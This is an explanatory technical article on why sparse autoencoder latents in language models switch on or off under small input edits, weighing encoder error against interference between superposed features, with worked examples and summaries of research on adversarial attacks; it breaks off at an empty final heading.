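# Why sparse autoencoder latents flip: encoder error or interference between features in the model

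## Superposed features, sparse autoencoders and flipped latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. Each state is a long vector of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a large set learned in training. The weights are called latents. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as a language or a sentiment, so interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, often treat the active latents as a description of what the model is representing at that moment.

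A small change to the text can change which latents are active. For example, adding an adjective before a noun can turn off a sizeable share of the latents that were active at the noun. A latent flips when it turns on or off between an input and a slightly altered version of it. Anyone who wants to monitor a model through its latents needs to know what causes flips, and that depends on what an SAE is meant to recover and how it does so.

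### Features as directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a vector of m numbers, the activation h. A single coordinate of this vector can respond to several unrelated properties of the text. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

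A common explanation is that the meaningful units are directions in the space of activations and need not line up with single neurons. Each property i that the model represents, a feature, has a direction d_i of length 1, and the activation is a sum:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Here z_i is the strength of feature i on this token, or zero if the feature is absent. The best-known support comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The definition of a feature is less settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions and treated a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular.

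The number of features in the sum, n, can be larger than the number of dimensions, m. At most m directions can be exactly perpendicular in m dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with m. In superposition, the model uses nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap a little. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) states the full assumption: n is much larger than m, the overlap |d_i·d_j| between any two directions stays below some small ε, and at most k of the strengths z_i are nonzero at once, with k far smaller than n.

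The overlap has a price. Suppose one reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with d_j, which measures how far h points along that direction. The result is

d_j·h = z_j + Σ z_i (d_i·d_j), summed over all i other than j.

The first term is the true strength. The rest is interference, the effect of other active features on this reading.

Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept two and dropped three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, taking the dot product with each feature's direction gives readings of 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting a little over 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes all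 four false readings, but also lowers the true one to just under 0.69.

If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their sum points exactly along feature 2, with length 0.62. Feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 produces the same h, so no method can tell the two cases apart from h alone. Superposition works only because such coincidences are rare when few features are active at a time.

### The sparse coding problem

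If activations have this form, then interpreting them is an inverse problem: find the directions, and find which few of them make up each activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) identifies this with sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers had studied since the 1990s. Collect the directions as the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, so that h = Dz. For a given D, one version of the problem asks for the best reconstruction with a limited number of active entries:

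minimize ‖h − Dz‖² subject to at most k nonzero entries in z.

Solving this exactly means searching over combinations. With 16,384 directions and 50 allowed to be active, there are about 10¹⁴⁶ combinations to consider. The usual way round is to replace the count of nonzero entries with the sum of their absolute values, the L1 norm:

minimize ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The constant λ sets how much reconstruction error one accepts for a sparser code. This version is convex, so standard iterative methods can solve it. *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun, 2008) notes that in the noiseless case the L1 solution coincides with the exact one if that solution is sparse enough. However, the penalty depends on how large each entry is as well as whether it is nonzero, so it pulls every active entry towards zero, as *Scaling and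 evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out.

In practice D is also unknown, so classical algorithms alternate between two tasks. Sparse inference holds D fixed and finds the code z for each activation. Dictionary learning holds the codes fixed and adjusts D to improve the reconstruction. The columns of D must keep length 1, since otherwise the algorithm could lower the penalty just by shrinking the codes and lengthening the columns to compensate. Inference can return bad codes even when the dictionary is perfect, and if the dictionary is wrong, the codes will be misleading even when inference is flawless.

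### What an SAE computes

An SAE handles both tasks with one network, in three steps:

s = W(h − b) + c (the encoder scores)

ẑ = σ(s) (the code)

ĥ = Dẑ + b (the reconstruction)

The encoder W is a matrix with one row per latent, and b and c are learned offsets. Each latent's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h plus a constant. The activation rule σ turns the scores into a sparse code. ReLU keeps the positive scores, TopK keeps the k largest, and JumpReLU keeps those above a threshold learned separately for each latent. The decoder sums the columns of D, weighted by the code. Training adjusts all the parameters to make ĥ close to h, and a ReLU SAE adds the L1 penalty to keep the code sparse.

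If the linear picture is right, z is the true strength of each feature in the model, and ẑ is the SAE's estimate of it. To keep the same distinction, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, call the learned directions latents and reserve "feature" for what the model itself represents. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, likewise treat a latent as a candidate unit of analysis that may not match a concept.

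A latent also has two directions, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. McDougall and colleagues initialize W as the transpose of D, then let the two diverge during training. The direction used to compute a latent's activation can therefore differ from the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction.

The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, an open collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, each have between about 16,000 and one million latents and were trained with a target of 10 to 150 active latents per activation. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations for 40 billion tokens.

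### Amortized inference

Encoding forty billion tokens means solving forty billion sparse inference problems. An iterative solver would start each from scratch, whereas an SAE's encoder is trained once and then computes each code with a matrix multiplication and a cutoff. This is called amortized inference. To amortize ordinarily means to spread out a cost, and Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, applies the word to the computation needed to solve many similar optimization problems. In Amos's image-modelling example, an optimizer takes 8 seconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems, and a trained network matches its solutions in 0.4 milliseconds.

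The idea is older than language-model SAEs. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a one-pass predictor of sparse codes for image patches and found that it ran at more than 100 times the speed of an exact solver. Their training objective penalized the distance between the optimized code and the prediction, with weight α. As α goes to infinity, the code must equal the prediction, and the system becomes a sparse autoencoder much like those above. They reported that this limit gave good representations when the code was not much longer than the input, but that a finite α gave better features for highly overcomplete codes, which are what SAEs on language models use. The result comes from small image patches and a different nonlinearity, so it suggests, but does not show, that forcing the code to equal the prediction could also give worse features in language-model SAEs.

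A less accurate code is not necessarily less stable. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues counted how often units changed between negative, zero and positive from one frame of a test video to the next, and the one-pass predictor's units changed less often than the exact solver's. *Representation Learning* (2012), a survey, suggests that this is because a fast encoder pushes the codes towards a smooth function of the input, whereas complete optimization gives codes that can jump.

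Bricken and colleagues had a second reason for choosing an SAE, besides scale. They worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features from h that the model itself cannot. An SAE encoder applies a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, as the model's own layers do, so it can extract features from superposition roughly as well as the model can. If that is right, some of the encoder's errors may resemble the model's own. The opposing view counts any shortfall simply as encoder error. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) measures the encoder against the best sparse code for the same activation and calls the difference the amortization gap.

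### Supports and flips

The support of an activation is the set of latents that are on:

S(h) = { i : ẑ_i > 0 }

Latent i flips between an input and a slightly altered version of it if i belongs to exactly one of S(h) and S(h′), where h and h′ are the activations at corresponding tokens. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) uses this criterion to score attacks on single latents.

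Other studies count only switches from on to off. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared prompts of the form "This is a shovel" with versions that put one to five compatible adjectives before the noun. They measured the fraction of originally active latents that switched off, looking only at the noun's tokens. This fraction was typically between 20% and 60% and rose with the number of adjectives. Huang and colleagues measured the chance that a latent stays on under paraphrase. In a GPT-2 SAE with 12,288 latents, this was 0.956 for latents active on at least half of all activations, but 0.585 for rare ones, active on between 0.5% and 5%.

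The choice of measure can change the conclusion drawn from an experiment. Li and colleagues had a language model replace one word of a prompt with a synonym. The overlap between the most active latents before and after fell by roughly 30%, yet none of the individual latents they tracked flipped. Both results can hold because the tracked latents had the highest or lowest activation on the original prompt, which made them the least likely to be near a cutoff, and because a latent can drop out of a list of the most active while staying active.

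A latent flips when it switches between zero and nonzero, so a fall from 0.1 to 0 is a flip, but a much larger fall from 4 to 2 is not. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) measures the size of changes. It averages the absolute change in each latent across variants of a prompt and keeps the large changes that recur in the same direction. Across 27 SAEs, added context and format wrappers produced stronger recurring changes than small edits to punctuation or wording. Some of those changes will be flips, but the score does not distinguish them from other changes.

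Instability between training runs differs from flipping because the input stays the same and the SAE changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. The latents that almost never reappeared had little individual effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, and as a group they spanned much the same region of activation space in every run. These results bear on whether the dictionary is right, but they don't measure flips, because a latent that appears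 in every run could still switch off when the input is paraphrased.

### A change in the model or in the reading

A trained SAE is a fixed function, so the same h always gives the same support, and a latent can flip only if h changes. That change may or may not include the feature the latent is supposed to track. Suppose a latent for hand tools turns off when "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel". The model may have stopped representing the tool at that token, in which case turning off was correct. Or z_i may have stayed the same and only ẑ_i dropped to zero.

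Existing observations do not settle whether a flipped latent reflects a change in the model or only in the autoencoder's output. After Li and colleagues altered one token adversarially, simple linear classifiers still found the prompt's general topic or tone in h, missing it at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. This shows that broad concepts survived, such as whether a prompt was harmful, but it is little evidence about the narrower features behind the latents that flipped. Bolik and colleagues looked at lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, and found that around 80% had scores near zero on the noun, with few strongly negative. We would expect a weak score both if the feature had faded and if a small disturbance had pushed a borderline latent below its cutoff. Paraphrase is not a clean test either, because some rare latents may encode the wording that a paraphrase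 replaces, as Huang and colleagues note.

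## What can make a latent flip

An edit to the text affects a latent through one number, its encoder score. If the edit changes the activation from h to h + Δh, the score of latent j changes by e_j·Δh, where e_j is row j of the encoder matrix W. The learned offsets are the same for both inputs, so they cancel.

### The parts of a score change

Write the activation as h = b + Σ z_i d_i + r, where r is whatever the dictionary directions leave unexplained. Suppose for now that these directions are the model's real feature directions, so that each z_i is a true strength. Then the score changes by

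Δs_j = (e_j·d_j) Δz_j + Σ (e_j·d_i) Δz_i + e_j·Δr, with the sum over all i other than j.

The term with Δz_j is the feature's own change, the only change the latent should respond to. The sum is leakage, the interference that other features add to this score as they grow or shrink. The term with Δr comes from parts of the activation for which the SAE has no direction. It may not be small, because the encoder multiplies e_j by the whole of h, including those parts. The public SAEs studied in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) leave between 6% and 22% of the variance in their activations unexplained.

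Leakage into latent j depends on the overlap between its encoder direction e_j and the other latents' decoder directions. Since e_j need not equal the latent's own decoder direction d_j, training can tilt e_j away from a feature that often leaks into the latent, even if d_j overlaps with that feature's direction.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the leakage into one reading when k features with random directions are active in m dimensions. The estimate is around √(k/m) times the strength of a single feature, which is about 0.16 for 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions. A small edit changes the leakage by less than this, and the size of the change depends on whether the features' contributions have the same sign. Suppose 50 features each change by 0.1, and each has an overlap of ±0.02 with e_j. If the contributions have random signs, they mostly cancel,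 and the score typically moves by about 0.014. If they all have the same sign, it moves by 0.1.

An attacker can search for an edit that makes the signs of the leakage agree. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) both argue that attacks on image classifiers work this way. Ordinary edits aren't chosen this way, but they aren't random either. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. When they do, their leakage adds up instead of cancelling.

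### What uses up the margin

A change in a latent's score flips the latent only if the change is large enough. Li defines a latent's margin as the distance its score must move, with all other scores fixed, before the activation rule changes its decision. With a fixed cutoff, the margin is the distance between the score and the cutoff; the other rules need slightly different formulas. Every flip ends with a crossing of the cutoff, whatever caused it, so the cutoff and interference are not competing explanations. It is more useful to ask what moved the score and what had already reduced the margin.

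The two can have different answers, as a small example shows. Take three features in two dimensions, with directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (−0.28, 0.96).

The encoder uses the same three vectors, with no offsets, and a latent is on when its score exceeds 0.65. Start with feature 2 alone at strength 1, then add a little of feature 1:

| Activation | Score of latent 1 | Score of latent 2 | Score of latent 3 |
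|---|---|---|---|
| d₂ | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| d₂ + 0.1d₁ | 0.70 | 1.06 | 0.572 |

At first only latent 2 is on. After the edit, latent 1 also turns on, with a value of 0.70, although the true strength of feature 1 is 0.1.

The score of latent 1 rose by 0.1, entirely because feature 1 changed. By itself, feature 1 at strength 0.1 would score only 0.1, well below the cutoff. The flip was possible because feature 2 was leaking a constant 0.6 into latent 1, which had already cut the margin from 0.65 to 0.05. Leakage alone raised latent 2's score by 0.06 and lowered latent 3's by 0.028, and neither crossed the cutoff.

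A sparse solver would avoid this error because it compares d₁ with what remains of h after subtracting the other latents' contributions, whereas the encoder compares d₁ with the whole of h. Several codes reconstruct the new activation exactly, and the one with the smallest total is (0.1, 1, 0), where latent 1 is far below 0.65.

*Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, 2020) writes the objective for the L1 version of the problem as half the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm. At the solution, the dot product of any inactive direction with the leftover is at most λ in size. With λ = 0.2, the solver gives latent 2 a value of 0.86. This reduces the dot product with d₁ from a raw score of 0.70 to 0.184, which is below λ, so latent 1 stays at exactly zero.

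For λ below 0.16, however, the solver gives latent 1 a small positive value. If every nonzero entry counts as "on", the best code has flipped too. Comparing an encoder with the best sparse code therefore requires applying the same cutoff to both or fixing λ beforehand. The best code also has something like a margin. Sulam and colleagues measure how far inactive directions are from entering the code and call this distance the encoder gap. In the example with λ = 0.2, the distance for latent 1 shrinks from 0.08 to 0.016 after the edit, so slightly more of feature 1 would have turned latent 1 on in the best code as well.

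A better encoder could have prevented the flip. If e₁ were (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0), its dot product would be 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂, and the score of latent 1 would have gone from 0 to 0.1. The same fix can't work for latent 2 because d₁ + d₃ = 1.2d₂. Any encoder row orthogonal to both d₁ and d₃ is therefore also orthogonal to d₂, and with such a row latent 2 could never turn on. This is a small case of a general limit on one-pass encoders that O'Neill and colleagues prove.

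### Two questions to ask of a flip

Calling the flip in the example an encoder error assumes that the best sparse code is the right standard. But the model also has to read its features out of h, and it may read them no better than the SAE does. So there are two things to check:

- Does the best sparse code of the new activation cross the cutoff too?
- Does the model's own later computation read the feature differently?

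Later layers read features much as an encoder does, and a negative bias can discard small amounts of interference, as in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, so units in the model have margins too. Li, Jiang and colleagues give the example of a unit that should fire only when two features are both present. It reads the sum of their two directions, so without interference its score is 0, 1 or 2. If the threshold is 1.5, a score of 1 or 2 gives the wrong output when interference shifts it by more than 0.5 toward the threshold.

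Suppose that in the three-direction example the next layer reads feature 1 as ReLU(d₁·h − β), where β is a threshold the model learned. The table shows two edits, each with two values of β. Latent 1 turns on in every row.

| Edit | β | Latent 1 in the best code | Next layer's reading | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5d₁ → 0.9d₁ | 0.65 | 0.5 → 0.9, crosses 0.65 | 0 → 0.25 | The feature grew and the model responded |
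| 0.5d₁ → 0.9d₁ | 1 | 0.5 → 0.9, crosses 0.65 | 0 → 0 | The feature grew but this layer ignored it |
| d₂ → d₂ + 0.1d₁ | 0.65 | 0 → 0.1, stays below | 0 → 0.05 | Interference misled the model and the SAE alike |
| d₂ → d₂ + 0.1d₁ | 1 | 0 → 0.1, stays below | 0 → 0 | Only the SAE's encoder was wrong |

If the best code and the model's reading both change, the flip is a correct report and needs no further explanation.

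If the best code changes and how the model uses the activation does not, the latent describes the activation correctly but is little help in predicting what the model will do. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades evidence about features along these lines. The claim that the network uses a feature is stronger than the claim that the feature is present in an activation, and it requires intervening on the feature and measuring how behaviour changes.

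When only the model's reading changes, it is harder to say whether the flip is an error. The encoder is wrong about the strength of feature 1, but it makes the same error as the model, so the flipped latent may predict the model's behaviour better than the best code would. Bricken and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they worried that iterative methods could be too strong. Someone who wants to know which features an activation contains should count this flip as an error, but someone monitoring what the model is about to do may prefer to keep it.

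If neither changes, the flip is an encoder error, and this is the clearest case of the amortization gap causing a flip. A better encoder would remove the flip without hiding anything about the model.

"The model's reading" is a simplification, since many units in later layers read the same activation, each with its own direction and bias. One unit may make the same error as the encoder while another does not. How well a feature can be recovered also depends on the mathematical form of the reading. Shi and colleagues describe two rarely active features that share a single dimension. A linear reading followed by a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any purely linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Fully answering the question about the model therefore requires specifying which part of the model reads the activation, or measuring the effect on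 the output.

### When the best code is the wrong standard

So far the dictionary has been correct. If it is not, the best sparse code is no longer a fair standard for the encoder.

Now the model's features stay the same, but the SAE has learned (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0) as its direction for latent 1. Feature 2 is again active alone at first, and adding feature 1 at strength 0.2 moves the activation from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.8). With the faulty dictionary, the exact code with the smallest total then gives about 0.57 to each latent. Latent 2 has fallen from 1 to below the 0.65 cutoff, so the best code flips it off, although feature 2 is at full strength throughout. The one-pass encoder still scores latent 2 along d₂, getting 1 before the edit and 1.12 after, and correctly leaves it on. A comparison with the best code would therefore count a missed flip against the encoder, even though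 the model's features show that the encoder is right about latent 2 and the solver is wrong.

This error is hard to rule out in a real language model because nobody knows the true directions. It may well be common. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that SAE dictionaries pointed in substantially wrong directions on synthetic data, where the true directions were known.

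A latent can also turn off because of how the dictionary divides up concepts. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for tools and another for yellow tools. The sparsest description of "yellow shovel" may use only the yellow-tool latent, because its direction already includes the tool direction. The tool latent then turns off even with optimal encoding, although the model still represents a tool. Researchers call this feature absorption.

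Bolik and colleagues considered absorption and leakage as explanations for the latents that disappeared when they put adjectives before a noun. If absorption were the main cause, the pattern should differ in Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reduce absorption, but it was broadly the same.

To test whether leakage could explain why latents switch off, they added up to 2,000 randomly chosen decoder directions, with random weights, to the activation at the noun. In the SAEs for Gemma 3 models, adding directions with positive weights switched off about as many latents as real adjectives did in some layers, mostly early and middle ones. But real adjectives tended to switch off more latents in deeper layers, and the added directions did not. In GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the added directions switched off many latents whether the weights were positive, negative or mixed. They concluded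 that leakage probably contributes but cannot be the whole explanation.

The simulation is rough. It scales the added vector to the length of the original activation, which is a very large disturbance, and the features that an adjective adds are not a random sample. It shows that strong leakage can switch off many latents, but not how strong the leakage is when someone writes "yellow shovel".

### Why geometry cannot assign the blame

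The two rows of the table that start from d₂ have the same activations, dictionary and encoder, and differ only in β, which is a property of the model. Inspecting the SAE or the overlaps between directions therefore cannot show whether the flip reflects interference in the model or an error confined to the encoder.

We can't settle this with the score equation either, because it holds for any code we put into it, and what counts as leakage depends on which features we assume are present. For example, the activation d₂ also equals 0.83d₁ + 0.83d₃. Under that description, latent 1's initial score of 0.6 consists of 0.83 from feature 1 itself plus leakage of −0.23 from feature 3, with no leakage from feature 2.

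In trained models, a large overlap may also have almost no effect on the output. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer model in which researchers can compute the direct weight from each input token to each possible next token. The largest weight from the token "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Its measured effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the token's most effective weights, because other paths outweigh it. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), describes such connections as real parts of the model that are essentially noise.

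Decoder directions also don't determine how latents behave. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two latents' decoder directions and the similarity of their activation patterns can vary independently, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that removing a latent can affect the output differently in different contexts, even though the direction removed is always the same.

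The most direct evidence that flips do not always match how the model itself uses its activations comes from Li, who set single latents to zero in small Pythia language models and recorded which latents then flipped in a TopK SAE one layer later. When one latent replaces another in a TopK code, the reconstruction loses one direction and gains another, each at roughly the size of the cutoff, however small the change in the activation. At the median, the latents that turned on or off changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's activation changed. The remainder r moved the opposite way and cancelled the excess.

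Li then predicted the later SAE's codes in two ways, one that allowed latents to flip and one that kept the original set, and wrote each prediction back into Pythia-70M with the remainder r held at its old value. Li measured how well the patched model reproduced the intervention's effect on the preference for the correct verb form, in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Allowing flips gave much more accurate codes, but the average error in the verb preference was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the original set and 0.237 for predicting no effect. The result covers one grammatical task and one pair of SAEs, and it depends on holding r fixed. In that setting, the flips were real changes in the SAE's code, but they made the change in the model look much larger than it was.

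## Interference between features inside the model

A latent can flip because changes in other features moved the activation along its direction, while the feature it stands for stayed the same. If later layers respond to that movement too, the cause lies in how the model stores its features. Researchers developed this explanation for adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. The argument has four steps:

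- The directions of different features overlap.
- An attacker can change many overlapping features a little at the same time.
- These small changes add up to what looks like a change in one target feature.
- Later layers respond as if the target feature had changed.

The evidence for this chain is good in toy networks, mixed in image classifiers and thin in language models.

### How much features overlap

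If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. The Welch bound gives a minimum for this overlap, and *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses it to analyse interference. For 128,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap between two directions (the root mean square) is at least 0.015.

An SAE's decoder directions can overlap more than they need to. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned four SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, three of them with a penalty on overlap between decoder directions. The SAE without a penalty had the most overlap. They then fine-tuned the language model around each SAE, and it solved about as many school mathematics problems with the penalized SAEs as with the unpenalized one. This test covered only one kind of task, and fine-tuning let the model adapt to each SAE.

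They also proved a bound for an idealized model in which the output depends on linear readings of the features. If someone changes one feature by δ, the average squared error in the output probabilities is at most proportional to

μ(Kσ² + δ²),

where μ is the average squared overlap between directions, K is the number of active features and σ² is the variance of their strengths. Halving μ halves the bound. Because it is an upper limit, the actual error can be much smaller.

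Overlap between features can also be meaningful. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models use overlapping directions to encode relations between features, and supports this with human ratings of a fairly small set of concepts. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) makes a similar point about steering, which means changing a feature inside a model to alter its behaviour. Steering one feature often affects others, and researchers have mostly attributed this to random packing. If the features are related in meaning, some of these effects may be useful to the model, and a latent that flips because of them may not be wrong.

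### How small changes add up

The pentagon from the toy network of Elhage and colleagues shows how the attack works. It stores five features in two dimensions, and the overlaps of feature 1 with the five features, itself included, are

(1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81).

If the strengths of the features change by δ₁ to δ₅, the reading of feature 1 changes by the sum of each δ_i times its overlap. Suppose the attacker can make a change of total size 0.1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squares of the δ_i. Changing only feature 1 moves the reading by 0.1. The best attack makes each δ_i proportional to its overlap, which moves the reading by 0.1 times the square root of the sum of the squares of the overlaps listed above, or 0.158.

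The attacker can move the reading by 0.122 without changing feature 1, by spreading the same budget over the other four features. That is more than changing feature 1 directly would achieve. However, it requires lowering the two features with negative overlap, which is impossible if they are already absent. If the attacker can only raise the two neighbours, the reading moves by 0.044.

If n features are spread evenly over m dimensions, each feature's squared overlaps with all n features, including itself, add up to n/m. An attack that doesn't change the target feature can still move its reading by the budget times √(n/m − 1). For 131,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 5.6 times the budget.

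When the feature directions are spread evenly, the most effective attack moves the activation along the target feature's own direction. In the pentagon, the attack on the other four features adds 0.122d₁ to the activation, just as if feature 1 had grown by 0.122. Anything that takes only the activation as input, whether an SAE encoder, an exact sparse solver or the model's next layer, therefore gives the same output in both cases. The flip comes entirely from interference inside the model, and no improvement to the encoder would prevent it. In the earlier three-direction example, by contrast, a sparse solver could attribute most of the score to another feature.

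This attack is much harder to carry out on a language model. To get the full factor of 5.6, the attacker would have to set about 131,000 feature strengths separately, and most features are absent from any given token. A person who edits text can only choose among the activations that some text produces.

### Attacks on toy networks

Elhage and colleagues used this attack in 2022. If W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, then WᵀW contains all the overlaps, and each row is a list like the one above. Without superposition, a row is 1 for the feature itself and 0 elsewhere. Superposition turns the zeros into small positive and negative numbers, which the attacker can exploit.

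"Toy Models of Superposition" first used gradient descent to search for attacks, but this worked badly when features were very rare, because the output ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time, leaving no gradient to follow. The researchers instead used each row of WᵀW as an attack, scaled to 10% of the average input size, and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training a network on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but removing it completely required attacks 80% as large as the input. The researchers were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are other good explanations.

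Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment to 30 networks with 100 possible features and 20 dimensions. They varied superposition by changing how often features were present, and attacked each network with a single gradient step after adding a little noise. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. They suggest that vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

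Changing how often features are present also changes the test inputs, so this experiment alone doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore also ran it in reverse, training networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs without changing how often features were present. These networks became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

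The best-controlled toy experiment is in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers before classifying it. Because the rule is known, the experimenters can recompute the right answer after an attack. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the right answer.

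They also worked out the best attack in theory. To push the answer from class j to class k, the input should change in proportion to

Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. An input for an unrelated class changes if its direction overlaps with the difference w_k − w_j. Attacks found by gradient search matched this prediction closely. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

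This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the gradient of the difference between two class scores is exactly the predicted direction. A gradient search ought to find that direction whether or not superposition is the cause. The controls are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When one class was forced to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

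They also varied the number of classes per dimension separately from the number of dimensions. The table gives the share of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack.

| Size of network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

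Accuracy falls steeply along each row, as crowding increases and the number of dimensions stays fixed. At two or more classes per dimension, the larger network is more accurate at the same level of crowding.

The same networks show why an attack on one network may work on another. When the inputs for different classes were uncorrelated, each training run arranged its directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between runs. When the inputs had a strong shared pattern of correlations, the runs learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

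### Attacks on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which are image classifiers built much like language models, with a bottleneck just before the final layer. For each successful attack, they measured how much it changed the scores of classes other than the original answer and the new one. If interference shapes the attack, the overlaps between class directions should predict these changes. For ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 with a 2-dimensional bottleneck, but only 0.16 with a 10-dimensional one.

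Yet the classifiers were almost equally easy to fool at every bottleneck size. With 2 dimensions, they classified 11.5% of attacked images correctly, and with 10 dimensions, 13.8%. Over the same range, accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability does not come from a general lack of capacity. Relieving the crowding at the final layer also did little to protect the network, so the attacks must have exploited other weaknesses, possibly including interference in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

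Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on inner layers of ResNet18 image classifiers that other researchers had made robust to different degrees. With the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust classifiers' activations better. Gorton and Lewis interpreted this as a sign of less superposition, since a more crowded representation should be harder for an SAE to reconstruct. But activations that vary in fewer directions are also easier to reconstruct, and squeezing features into fewer directions can increase their overlap.

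They also counted active latents on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of ResNet18, a strong multi-step attack raised the average number from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. The strong attack's result fits the idea that attacks activate many features at once, but a count can't show whether each latent turned on because its feature grew, because other features leaked into it, or because the encoder made an error.

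Stevinson and colleagues report preliminary SAE results on another image model, CLIP. They passed the activations of attacked images through an SAE and fed the reconstruction to the next layer. The model still misclassified at least 98% of the images at three of the four layers they tested, and 89% at the last. The active latents therefore carried most of what made the attack work.

Apart from these results, both papers measure a network's outputs, and neither tests the SAE latents of a language model. They show that interference can cause a network to make errors, but not how often it flips a latent when someone edits a sentence.

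### Whether later layers respond

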